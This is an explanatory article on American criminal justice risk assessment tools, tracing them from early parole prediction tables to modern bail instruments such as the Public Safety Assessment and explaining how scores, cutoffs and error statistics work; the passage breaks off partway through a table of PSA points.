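# Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools in the United States: History, Secrecy and Scrutiny

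## What is a criminal justice risk assessment tool, and who uses it?

A criminal justice risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that combines facts about a person, mostly age and criminal record, into a score predicting a future event such as a missed court date or a new arrest. In the United States, judges, prison officials, parole boards and police departments consult these scores when deciding whom to release, how closely to supervise someone, or whom to watch.

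Judges usually receive a short report. The Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* is a sample report on an invented defendant whom police arrested on 8 April 2026 for trespass and a first theft. The defendant scores 2 for failure to appear (missing a required court date) and 3 for new criminal activity, each on a scale of 1 to 6, and has no flag for violence. The report then lists the answers to nine questions, which show that the defendant is 23 or older, has a misdemeanour conviction and an earlier sentence to incarceration, and has no record of missed court dates. It ends with a suggested release condition ("Pretrial Monitoring Level 1, Passive") and a key to the scores. According to the key, someone with these scores is 90% likely to appear in court and 75% likely to get through the pretrial period (from arrest to the end of the case) without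 a new arrest.

The tool behind that form is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is used at the bail stage and was funded by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures. Its weights are published, and a clerk could work out a score on paper. The PSA is actuarial, meaning its predictions are based on the recorded outcomes of past cases. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), a report to the president, contrasts actuarial tools with structured judgement, in which an expert uses a checklist as a guide but still reaches the conclusion from experience. The department counts even the simplest actuarial tools as artificial intelligence because the federal definition it follows sets no minimum level of technical complexity.

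### One case from arrest to parole

Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man for burglary. A score may have affected him even before the arrest. Some police departments have used software to rank places or people by predicted crime, and commanders have used the rankings to decide where to send patrols and whom to watch. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND study for the Council on Criminal Justice, recounts how Chicago kept such a ranking of people, the Strategic Subjects List, and later dropped it.

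The bail hearing comes next. A pretrial services agency or a prosecutor makes a recommendation, and a judge or other judicial officer decides whether the defendant, who has not yet been convicted, goes home with few or no conditions, goes home under supervision, has to post bail, or stays in jail. Besides the PSA, states and counties use Virginia's VPRAI, Ohio's ORAS-PAT and a pretrial version of COMPAS, a commercial assessment from the company equivant (Northpointe until 2017). The federal courts have their own tool, the PTRA.

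Many courts add a decision framework, a local table that converts scores into a recommendation. In the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, scores of 2 for failure to appear and 3 for new arrest lead to release level 1, while scores of 4 and 6 lead to level 3. The table for New Orleans judges is on the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024), which describes it as an additional tool and leaves the decision to the judicial officer.

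If the man pleads guilty or loses at trial, the sentencing judge may receive a presentence report. In Montana, according to slides by the Crime and Justice Institute, a non-profit that advises states, the court can ask a probation and parole officer to write one within 30 business days of the plea or verdict. The report must cover his social and criminal history, the offence, his behavioural health, and his education and work. Some states also require a risk assessment. The National Center for State Courts' *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing* (2011) quotes a Tennessee law requiring presentence reports to include the results of a validated instrument. The judge then chooses a sentence within the range that statutes and guidelines allow, and typically considers the chance of reoffending as one factor. The Level of Service tools (LSI-R and LS/CMI) and COMPAS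 are common at this stage.

In prison, corrections officials choose a prisoner's facility, housing unit, and available programmes and jobs. They want to know, among other things, who will be violent in custody, but the Department of Justice reports that most tools used for prison classification predict reoffending after release, and that tools designed and tested to predict misconduct in custody are less common. Federal prisons use PATTERN, the tool used to carry out the First Step Act of 2018. A PATTERN score can affect a prisoner's release date because it helps determine eligibility for earned time.

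In states with discretionary parole, a board decides whether a prisoner leaves before his sentence ends. Wang (2025), who compiled state parole statutes for the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, found that most boards must consider static factors such as the nature of the crime or the results of a risk assessment. Among 28 states with data through 2023 or 2024 in the Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective* (2025), some boards granted parole to more than three in four applicants and others to barely one in four. After his release, another risk score may help his supervising officer decide how closely to watch him.

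A person may well be assessed with a different tool at each stage of the criminal justice process. A state-by-state dataset from the federal Office of Justice Programs lists Hawaii as using ORAS-PAT before trial and LSI-R in prison. The Nebraska Department of Correctional Services' *Risk Assessment Study* (2025) examines how to align the practices of the state's probation and prison agencies.

At all these stages, the score is generally advisory, and a human official has the formal authority to decide. Warren and colleagues still class individual risk assessment as a high-risk use of technology because nominally advisory scores often shape what officials do.

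### Inputs, weights, cutoffs and an outcome

Every actuarial tool has the same four parts, two of which are inputs and weights. The inputs are the facts the tool uses. Some tools use more than 100 and others fewer than ten, and the long-term trend is towards fewer. Some inputs are fixed, such as past convictions, while others can change, such as participation in drug treatment. The weights determine how much each fact counts, and in the simplest designs every fact counts the same.

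Cutoffs turn the resulting number into a category such as low, moderate or high risk. Developers typically set them when they build or test the tool, and "high risk" has no common meaning across tools. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on these tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 35% chance of reoffending should count as high, and whether violent crime calls for a lower threshold. No one can answer these questions from data, because a low cutoff flags more people who would not have offended and a high one misses more people who go on to offend. Whoever sets the cutoff is therefore also deciding, perhaps without much noticing, how much liberty to trade for safety.

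The predicted outcome needs the most care because judges care about crime, but developers' records mostly contain arrests. *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that supports the PSA's users, defines "new criminal activity" as an arrest while on pretrial release.

Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Police never hear of many crimes, or never find out who committed them, and they sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. If they patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people carrying the same drugs face different chances of arrest, and a tool built on arrest records will treat that difference as a difference in risk. The Department of Justice gives the example of a model that uses housing stability to predict arrest. Such a model can reproduce the biases of the housing market through its input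 and those of policing through the outcome it predicts. Using convictions instead would exclude some mistaken arrests, but convictions depend on prosecutors and plea bargains. The department notes that developers may choose arrests simply because the data are readily available.

Montana's "75% Likely Arrest-Free" is a forecast of what police will do as well as what the defendant will do. Failure to appear similarly depends on the judge, because the PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something like it. The definition also treats a defendant who fled the state the same as one who missed the bus to court.

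### Measuring the errors

An invented example is enough to define the usual statistics. A court releases 100 people, and a tool labels each one high or low risk. Police arrest 20 of them again before their cases end.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-risk label | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the predicted outcome, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a high-risk label, here 24 of 80, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label, here 4 of 20, or 20%.

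In this example, 24 of the 40 people labeled high-risk, or 60%, had no new arrest. That is the chance that a high-risk label turns out wrong, and it is much higher than the false positive rate, though people easily confuse the two. Much of the dispute over COMPAS and race is about which of these percentages to compare between racial groups.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that turn out right, is 72% (16 plus 56). A rule that labels everybody low risk would be right about 80 people out of 100, so it would be more accurate than the tool, even though it is useless. The problem grows as the outcome gets rarer. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Violent arrests before trial can be about that rare. On the Montana form, a defendant without the violence flag is 96% likely to have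 no such arrest. When an outcome is rare, it is still unlikely even for people with high scores. In a California comparison of pretrial tools that the Department of Justice cites, only about a sixth to a quarter of the people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offence.

Researchers therefore often report the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. In 16 × 56 = 896 of them, the person with the new arrest is labeled high and the other person low. In another 608 pairs, both people have the same label, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (896 + 304) / 1,600 = 0.75. Real tools usually have finer scales with fewer ties, and the AUC then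 summarizes performance across all possible cutoffs.

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so an AUC of 0.75 does not mean that the tool is right about 75% of people. If a developer halved every predicted probability, the AUC would not change.

A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome at the predicted rate, which the AUC does not measure. If the developer had predicted new arrests for 40% of the high-risk people, the tool would be calibrated for that label, since 16 of the 40 had one. Calibration can also mean that the same score goes with the same rate in every group, which matters for fairness. Suppose that half of the 40 were women, and that 5 of the 20 women but 11 of the 20 men had a new arrest. Then "high risk" would mean a 25% chance of a new arrest for a woman and a 55% chance for a man.

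Montana's key is a calibration claim, meaning that about 75 of every 100 people who score 3 for new criminal activity should avoid a new arrest. The Superior Court of Calaveras County gives 78% for the same score. For a score of 2 on failure to appear, it gives 85%, while Montana gives 90%. The percentages have to come from local records, and someone has to keep checking them. Very few studies that test these tools report calibration measures, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

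### Weighted sums, machine learning and ownership

Most tools in use are weighted sums. Staff or software multiply each fact by its weight, add up the results and compare the total with the cutoffs. Developers often find the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates how much each fact raises the odds of the outcome when the other facts stay the same. They may then round the weights to whole points, as the PSA's developers appear to have done.

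In a machine learning model, a fact doesn't have to add a fixed amount to the result. A random forest, for example, builds many decision trees from past cases and combines their predictions. In such a model, a missed court date could count heavily for a 20-year-old and hardly at all for a 50-year-old. The drawback is that nobody can check the result by hand.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found a single working example of advanced machine learning in this field, a random forest that informs Pennsylvania's parole board. PATTERN could count as a second, depending on the definition. The Department of Justice cites its development as a case of boosted regression, which the department groups with machine learning, but the finished tool still assigns points to each item. The evidence is mixed on whether the extra complexity improves predictions. The department cites a study by Kleinberg and colleagues,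 in which boosted decision trees clearly beat logistic regression at predicting missed court dates, and another by Jung and colleagues, in which simple rules did as well as a random forest. One possible reason for the mixed results is that the tools use only a few simple facts about age and criminal record, which leaves few hidden patterns for machine learning to find.

A simple tool is not always open to public inspection. Anyone can look up the PSA's factors, weights and supporting studies. Equivant publishes limited documentation of COMPAS, though researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Purchased tools also seem less likely to have been tested locally. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, published in 2017, draws on responses from 43 states. Agencies had purchased 61% of the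 state-standardised tools used in prisons. Of the state-standardised tools across all stages, 58% of those purchased had no validation study (a test of predictions against recorded outcomes) on the local population, while all those that a state had developed or adapted had one. These figures are nine years old and based on small numbers, with only 22 states in the case of prisons.

### How widespread the tools are

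Every state appears to use some form of risk assessment, according to the Department of Justice, and most have a statute or court rule on the subject. The claim about every state comes from a survey of probation and parole, so it does not show that all states score defendants at bail. Practice before trial varies more because counties often choose for themselves. In the 2017 scan, 54% of states left the choice of pretrial tool to local jurisdictions, while 89% had a statewide standard in prisons.

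Around 2020, two advocacy organisations built Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a database covering more than 1,000 counties. They found that 11 entire states and 178 further counties used one of the common national tools at the pretrial stage. They also interviewed pretrial officials, and The Appeal's *New data suggests risk assessment tools have little impact on pretrial incarceration* reports that few jurisdictions were monitoring whether the tools served their purpose.

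The PSA has kept spreading since. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that adopted it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and nearly 150 counties and cities elsewhere, including Los Angeles County, Cook County, which includes Chicago, and Harris County, which includes most of Houston. Several entries date from 2025 and 2026. The list records where use of the PSA began, so it could still include places that have since dropped it. Nobody seems to have a better count. Andrea Headley directs the Georgetown University lab behind a new tracker of AI in criminal justice in the 100 largest cities. She says in StateScoop's *New ‘Justice AI Tracker’ watches how police, courts are using AI* (2026) that there is no reliable, up-to-date way to see where agencies use such tools.

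## How did risk scores enter American courts?

Risk scores entered American criminal justice through parole. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many states replaced fixed prison terms with indeterminate sentences. A judge set a range, such as one to twenty years, and a parole board later decided when to release the prisoner. Stevenson and Cox (2026) report in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that the seriousness of the crime had little influence on that decision. Board members asked what type of person the prisoner was and whether he had reformed.

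Early parole boards had no agreed way to decide whom to release. Minnesota's board adopted a rule in 1911 telling members to consider a prisoner's conduct, history, character and crime, along with the probability that he would behave if released. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, complained that nobody had settled how much each of these should count. Other boards relied on short interviews, and some weighed things that had nothing to do with risk. Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, cites a study of Alabama, where nearly twice as many Black as white prisoners won parole in 1940, as white employers wrote to ask for farm hands and servants.

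The idea of a score came from an argument over Massachusetts parole data. In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor, compared 300 men who had succeeded on parole with 300 who had violated it, using about sixty pieces of information about each. Most of the differences looked small, and he concluded that the board had almost no useful information on which to base its decisions. Hornell Hart, a researcher in Iowa, replied that small differences add up, such as the fact that 4% of the violators and none of the successes had reported a mother with an arrest or jail record. Hart wanted to convert many such facts into points, so that a board could learn, for example, that a prisoner had 93 points and that 19% of the men with that score had violated parole. He thought Massachusetts could halve its parole violations by using information already in its files.

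### Burgess's table

In 1926, prisoners killed a deputy warden in Illinois during an escape. Police searched the deputy warden's office and found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission to examine the parole system, and Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, joined it. Burgess was not a statistician, and Stevenson and Cox report that he sat in on a colleague's statistics course to brush up.

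For the commission's 1928 report, Burgess used the official files of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and classified each man on 21 factors, including previous work. A man earned one point for each factor on which his category had a lower rate of parole violation than his prison as a whole, so the highest possible score was 21. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of the men had violated parole. The rate was 12.2% for men with a record of regular work, 24.3% for irregular work, 30.3% for casual work and 44.4% for no work record. Regular and irregular workers therefore got a point each, and the others got none.

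Burgess then counted how many men at each level had violated parole. These were the results for Joliet:

| Points | Violation rate | Men in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 1.5% | 68 |
| 14–15 | 2.2% | 140 |
| 13 | 8.8% | 91 |
| 12 | 15.1% | 106 |
| 11 | 22.7% | 110 |
| 10 | 34.1% | 88 |
| 7–9 | 43.9% | 287 |
| 5–6 | 67.1% | 85 |
| 2–4 | 76.0% | 25 |

About 4 of the 208 men with 14 or more points violated parole, compared with about 76 of the 110 men with six or fewer. But the largest group, with seven to nine points, had a violation rate of 43.9%, which is not much help to a board deciding about one man. The test was also easy, because Burgess had awarded the points using the records of the same 1,000 men.

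Some of his categories were matters of opinion. Under "social type", the choices included hobo, ne'er-do-well, mean citizen, drunkard, gangster, recent immigrant, farm boy and drug addict. Vold objected that one man could be several of these at once, and doubted that anyone else would sort 1,000 cases the same way. Other factors included race or nationality, mental age, psychiatric personality type, and whether the judge or prosecutor had recommended leniency. Almost all the factors described the man as he was at sentencing; the main exception was his punishment record in prison.

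Illinois began using prediction tables in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) told prison officials that the average citizen was hostile to parole and would change his mind only if shown proof that it protected the public. Prison actuaries gave the parole board the violation rate for each applicant's group. The board also had a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history and a hearing with the prisoner. Burgess warned against using the rate too mechanically. Parole officers also received the rate, and Burgess saw their job as preventing predicted failures.

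Burgess also reported that parolees from one prison had violated parole 24.4% less often than the table predicted. At another prison, the difference was 40%, or 18.8% after he adjusted for the board's preference for low-risk men. He attributed much of the improvement to better supervision and careful selection.

Later researchers found the same kind of gap but drew a less flattering conclusion. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes a test of a newer Illinois table, published in 1938, on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Violations were again lower than predicted throughout the table. Lloyd Ohlin found the same in a larger study of 8,013 parolees and concluded that the table was out of date and should be adjusted every year. A shortfall in violations alone doesn't show whether parole has improved or the table has become outdated, and both may have been true in Illinois.

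### The Gluecks

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple at Harvard, were working on prediction at the same time. Their *500 Criminal Careers* (1930) followed 510 men from the Massachusetts Reformatory for five years after their parole ended, whereas Burgess had stopped at the end of parole. It found that about 80% had not reformed, but that figure depends on a broad definition of failure that included some non-criminal behaviour.

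The Gluecks started with about fifty factors and dropped the weak predictors. Their table for parole boards used seven, including earlier crimes and imprisonment, work habits, "mental abnormality" and offenses inside the reformatory. They also weighted the factors by adding up the failure percentages for the categories a man fell into, so a higher score meant a worse risk. After parole, 7.1% of the men who scored from 274 to 325 were total failures, compared with 82.8% of those who scored 476 or more.

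Burgess had used many factors with equal weights, while the Gluecks had used a few factors with unequal weights. Vold tried both methods on 1,192 Minnesota parolees and found that they ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be identical). Ohlin later found that 12 factors predicted as well as Burgess's 21. Simple addition has continued to predict well since then, which is one reason many tools still use whole-number points.

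### The eugenics argument

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Stevenson and Cox argue that risk assessment grew out of eugenic criminology, which attributed most crime to certain people's inborn defects and played down their circumstances. Its supporters wanted to confine such people indefinitely, partly to stop them from having children. Indeterminate sentences made this possible, but someone had to distinguish the "normals" from the incorrigible. On this account, risk scores were a way to do that. Researchers with eugenic aims had also developed much of early mathematical statistics.

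The case is strongest for the Gluecks. They wanted a panel of medical experts to replace the judge at sentencing, with the power to hold dangerous people for life if necessary. They also advocated sterilising some women offenders. Yet their first tool left out race, which most tools of the time included. Clark Tibbitts, a student of Burgess who became an Illinois prison actuary, built a tool that gave men "black marks" for bad signs, including being Black.

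The evidence about Burgess is more indirect. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he co-wrote quoted a leading eugenicist with approval. His factors included mental age, a concept tied to the eugenic category of "feeblemindedness". But he was best known for explaining crime by the conditions of city neighbourhoods, and Stevenson and Cox concede that he wrote little about biological causes. They acknowledge that most educated people of the time accepted the basic aims of eugenics, so his membership is weak evidence of why he built this tool. In his 1936 speech he asked for job training and blamed courts and prisons for many failures on parole, which fits awkwardly with a belief in born criminals. The Illinois scandal and the public's distrust of parole seem enough to explain why officials wanted a table, so eugenic ideas are more helpful in explaining its contents.

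Stevenson and Cox caution that bad origins do not automatically make present use wrong. They note that a judge relying on intuition could follow the same eugenic logic, and that a court could use a score to offer people help. Their concern is preventive confinement, or locking people up for crimes they have not yet committed, especially when the people labelled high risk come disproportionately from groups that eugenicists called inferior.

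Gross makes a related point about race in a review of *Against Prediction*, a history and critique by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt. Harcourt argues that the problem with racial profiling is the profiling. Gross replies that race and profiling are hard to separate, because the social scientists who built the first parole tools were developing theories of race in the same years.

### Experts against tables

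Psychiatrists complained instead that the tables ignored the prisoner's mind. Their complaint became part of a long dispute between supporters of clinical prediction, in which an expert studies a case and forms a judgement, and supporters of statistical, or actuarial, prediction. Early attempts to outperform the tables did poorly. One team scored 221 boys from a New York training school on 95 items, 28 of them about personality, but could not show that the psychiatric items improved the predictions.

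Ferris Laune, the first Illinois prison actuary, collected inmates' hunches about 150 men they knew. Nathan Leopold, who was serving a life sentence for a notorious murder, helped him. By 1950, researchers could check 110 of the cases. The hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither had done much better than giving everyone the same prediction.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinical judgment with statistical prediction across about twenty studies, including Burgess's. The statistical method did at least as well in all but one. A review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, many from medicine and education. Statistical prediction was clearly better in 63, clinical prediction in 8, and the rest were roughly ties. Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula.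 If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the prediction. Nearly every modern tool allows overrides for this reason, although officials may see such exceptions more often than they occur.

The experts were easy to beat, though. Ohlin and a colleague, Otis Dudley Duncan, found that 22 published parole tables reduced errors by an average of 16% compared with making the same prediction for everyone. Schuessler explains that most applicants had middling scores, for which the violation rate was close to the average. This may partly explain why Illinois was still the only state routinely using such tables in 1955.

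### The Salient Factor Score

The federal parole board adopted the method in the 1970s. *Parole Decision-Making* (Hoffman and Beck, 1974) describes the Salient Factor Score, which the board had used nationwide since November 1973. The developers examined 66 variables for 902 people released from federal prisons in 1970 and kept nine. They rejected some variables that predicted well, such as arrests without a conviction, because using them against an individual seemed unethical.

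Prior convictions and prior incarcerations earned up to two points each, with two for a clean record. The other seven items earned one point apiece:

- a first commitment at 18 or older
- a current offence that did not involve car theft
- no earlier parole revocation
- no history of heroin, cocaine or barbiturate dependence
- a high school education
- at least six months of work or full-time school in the last two years in the community
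- a plan to live with a spouse or children

The total ran from 0 to 11. Hoffman and Beck chose simple addition because more elaborate methods tended to fit the original cases better but lose their advantage on new ones.

They tested the score on 1,581 other released prisoners. A good outcome meant two years without a new sentence of 60 days or more, a return to prison for breaking the rules of release, or an outstanding warrant for absconding. In the "very good" group (9 to 11 points), 91.2% had a good outcome, compared with 55.4% in the "poor" group (0 to 3 points). A board that kept everyone in the "poor" group in prison would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

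The board combined the score with the severity of the offence in a grid of four risk levels and six severity levels. Each cell gave the customary range of time to serve. An examiner panel could go outside the range if it gave written reasons and another examiner agreed. It could also replace the score with its own judgement if it explained why in writing. The stated purpose was to make decisions more rational, consistent and fair. Courts now use decision frameworks similar to this grid at bail.

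By then parole was losing support. According to the textbook chapter *Indeterminate Sentencing*, critics had complained that prisoners whom officers disliked for their politics, religion or race had little hope of release, and rising crime made others doubt that the system reformed anyone. States began returning to fixed terms. In 1984 Congress abolished parole for future federal prisoners, effective in 1987. Chicago Appleseed (2025) attributes that decision largely to concerns that parole rulings were inconsistent, subjective and opaque, the same problems the grid had been meant to fix.

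Gross reports that 26 states had followed California and the federal government in adopting actuarial tools for parole by 2004, even as parole declined. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) finds that most parole authorities have adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk tools. Legislators and officials had also begun to find other uses for prediction.

### Four generations of tools

Researchers usually sort risk assessment into four generations. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*, the first is unaided professional judgement. The second is actuarial tools built on fixed (static) facts, including Burgess's work and the Salient Factor Score. The third added changeable (dynamic) facts. Fourth-generation tools also help staff plan a person's supervision and treatment and track progress.

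The Level of Service Inventory is the standard example of the third generation. Don Andrews and James Bonta, two psychologists in Canada, developed it to help probation staff decide how closely to supervise people and which problems to work on. Its revised version, the LSI-R, has 54 items covering money, family, friends, leisure and attitudes as well as criminal record. Under the theory behind it, people with high scores should get more help, through intensive programmes that target whatever is driving their offending, while low-risk people should mostly be left alone.

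Gross notes that eight states were using the LSI-R in parole decisions. Other parole tools had been getting shorter, but the LSI-R returned to using many factors. Gross reports that Harcourt attributes this partly to agencies also using it for other purposes. Unemployment, which is a reason to offer job training in a treatment plan, can become a reason to keep someone in prison when a parole board uses the tool.

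The history doesn't fit this scheme neatly. The Salient Factor Score is classified as second-generation, although it asked about recent work and future living arrangements. Laune was already trying to measure prisoners' changing attitudes in the 1930s. The PSA, one of the newest major tools, appeared in 2013 but counts as second-generation because it uses only age and criminal history.

### From prison release to sentencing

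Virginia brought risk scores into sentencing to save prison space. In 1994 its legislators abolished parole and lengthened the time that people convicted of violent crimes would serve. They expected the prisons to fill, so they asked the state's new sentencing commission whether a risk tool could identify the safest quarter of the property and drug offenders who would otherwise go to prison. Judges could give those people probation or another alternative. The commission began testing a points worksheet in several courts in 1997 and extended it statewide in 2002. Judges remained free to ignore the recommendation. From 2001, Virginia also used risk scores for sex offences, where a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

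Commercial tools spread at about the same time. Tim Brennan, a statistician, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme, founded Northpointe in Michigan in 1989. They wanted to improve on the Level of Service Inventory and released COMPAS in 1998. Its full name, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, reflects its original market of agencies deciding how to supervise and treat people. New York tried it in probation departments in 2001. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, adopted it in 2008 to help relieve a crowded jail, and Wisconsin later used it from sentencing through to parole. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and had at first wanted to stay away from the courts. The Canadian company Constellation Software bought Northpointe in 2011, and Northpointe became equivant in 2017.

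Prison crowding also led legislators to make assessment compulsory. Kentucky's prison population had grown by about 45% in a decade, more than three times the average for state prisons. In 2011 the state passed House Bill 463, which required judges to consider risk assessments at both bail and sentencing. Its supporters forecast savings of more than $400 million over ten years. Several other states passed similar laws around that time, and Stevenson and Cox count at least 27 states that now use the tools in sentencing. They note that research has not found dramatic gains from adopting the tools so far, perhaps partly because judges often depart from the recommendations.

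### Bail

Scoring at the bail stage began as a way to help poor defendants. In 1961 the Manhattan Bail Project sent law students into New York's courts to interview people who had just been arrested. Defendants earned points for a steady job, a settled address and family nearby, and the project recommended release without bail for those with enough points. The students were predicting only whether defendants would return to court.

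A 1984 federal law allowed judges to detain defendants before trial to protect the public, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Salerno* in 1987. Before then, according to Stevenson and Cox, many people had believed it was unconstitutional to detain a mentally competent person for being dangerous. Bail tools could now forecast whether defendants who had not been convicted would commit new crimes, as well as whether they would miss court dates.

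Kentucky was well placed to use risk scores because it had banned commercial bail bonds in 1976 and had a statewide agency whose staff already interviewed defendants. Under a 2011 law, judges were to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money up front, unless they found a reason not to. In 2013 Kentucky became the first state to use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

John Arnold, a former energy trader, and his wife Laura set up the foundation behind the PSA. The foundation complained that most places used no tool, which left judges to rely largely on instinct, and that many of the available tools required an interview, which took time and money. The PSA needed only records. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey who led the work, compared it to how baseball teams had replaced scouts' hunches with statistics.

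Her home state, New Jersey, went furthest. A 2013 study of the state's county jails found that 12% of the people in them were there because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less. The state constitution also gave almost every defendant a right to bail, so a judge could not openly detain a dangerous person who had money. Judges usually got around this by setting bail very high in the hope that the defendant could not pay it. In 2014, a committee led by the state's chief justice, Stuart Rabner, called for an end to both problems. It won support from Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, and from civil liberties groups. At the time, many bail reformers who later turned against risk tools still favoured them.

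Legislators passed the reform that summer, and in November voters amended the constitution to allow detention without bail. The new system took effect on 1 January 2017. Judges now receive PSA scores when they decide on release and may set money bail only as a last resort. A prosecutor who wants a defendant held until trial must ask for a hearing.

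## How does a tool turn a record into a score?

Developers build a risk assessment tool by searching old cases for characteristics, such as age or past convictions, that correlate with an outcome such as rearrest (Connecticut Sentencing Commission, 2019). They then turn the best predictors into points. They do not need to know why a correlation exists. In New York City, for example, defendants without a phone miss more court dates, perhaps because nobody can remind them or because they are poorer and have more trouble getting to court. The city's tool deducts the same number of points whatever the reason.

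New York's tool, the Release Assessment, is a useful example because its developers published almost every step. Judges receive it at arraignment, a defendant's first court appearance. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020) describes how a research team from Luminosity and another from the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York rebuilt an older version.

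### Building a tool in New York

The teams began with records of more than 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which runs the tool. Unlike Burgess, they built the tool on one set of cases and tested it on another.

They then had to define the outcome. They counted a failure to appear when a judge issued a bench warrant, which is an order to arrest someone who has missed court. They followed each person until the case ended, as developers of pretrial tools usually do. Someone whose case lasts a year therefore has more court dates to miss than someone whose case lasts a month. Developers of tools for convicted people more often choose a fixed follow-up period, such as two years.

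Next, the teams tried about 2,000 possible inputs, most of them variations on a few themes. For example, a misdemeanour conviction could count no matter when it happened, or only if it happened in the last year. The teams worked separately for several months, and each cut the list to between eight and ten inputs. Both found that the number of past events and how recent they were mattered. The final tool has eight inputs, which cover bench warrants, convictions, pending cases, time at the last two addresses and whether the person has a phone.

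The developers grouped some inputs into categories. For example, among released people with no bench warrant in the past five years, 11.3% missed a court date, compared with 23.2% of people with one warrant and 27.6% of people with two. The rate rose much more with the first warrant than with the second, so the developers didn't add the same amount to the score for every warrant.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which produces a coefficient for each fact. A coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient of 0.738 multiplies the odds of a missed date by e^0.738, or about 2.1. That was the result for a bench warrant within the past year, compared with none in five years. Finally, the developers scaled the coefficients and rounded them to whole points. These are some of the results:

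| Fact | Coefficient | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Last bench warrant within the past year | 0.738 | 6 |
| Last bench warrant one to two years ago | 0.544 | 4 |
| No phone | 0.455 | 3 |
| At least one pending case | 0.308 | 3 |
| Any conviction in the past year | 0.213 | 2 |
| Any felony conviction in the past ten years | 0.128 | 1 |

Rounding throws away some information. A defendant loses three points for a pending case and three for not having a phone, although the coefficient for the phone is almost 50% larger. The developers rounded because they wanted everyone in the courtroom to be able to inspect a score and correct it during the hearing. For the same reason, they chose regression over less transparent methods such as a random forest.

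Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each unfavourable fact, so a higher score means lower risk. The tool had an AUC of 0.677 on the cases held back for testing. The developers estimated that 93% of people with 25 points would attend every court date, compared with 42% of people with 0 to 3 points. More than a third of all cases had the full 25 points.

Those percentages are partly estimates that nobody can check directly, because nobody knows whether the people judges kept in jail would have come to court. Judges are more likely to jail people with bad records, so if the developers had left out those who were jailed, they would have underestimated how often people miss court. The developers used a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes.

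The developers' last step was to set cutoffs for recommending release on recognizance, which means release on a promise to return to court. They wanted to recommend it for as many people as possible without increasing the number of missed court dates. In their 2014 test set, 5,648 misdemeanour cases involved a missed date. They projected 1,437 such cases with a cutoff of 24 points and 7,001 with a cutoff of 5. They chose a cutoff of 12, for which they projected 5,836. They used the same method to set cutoffs of 16 for non-violent felonies and 19 for violent ones.

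### Scoring one defendant with the PSA

The PSA's developers wanted one set of points that would work anywhere in the country. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, they used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. Later studies have tested the points in many of the places that use them.

The tool has nine inputs and three outcomes. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives all the points:

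| Input | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Charge already pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Past felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Past violent conviction | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
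| Missed court date in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

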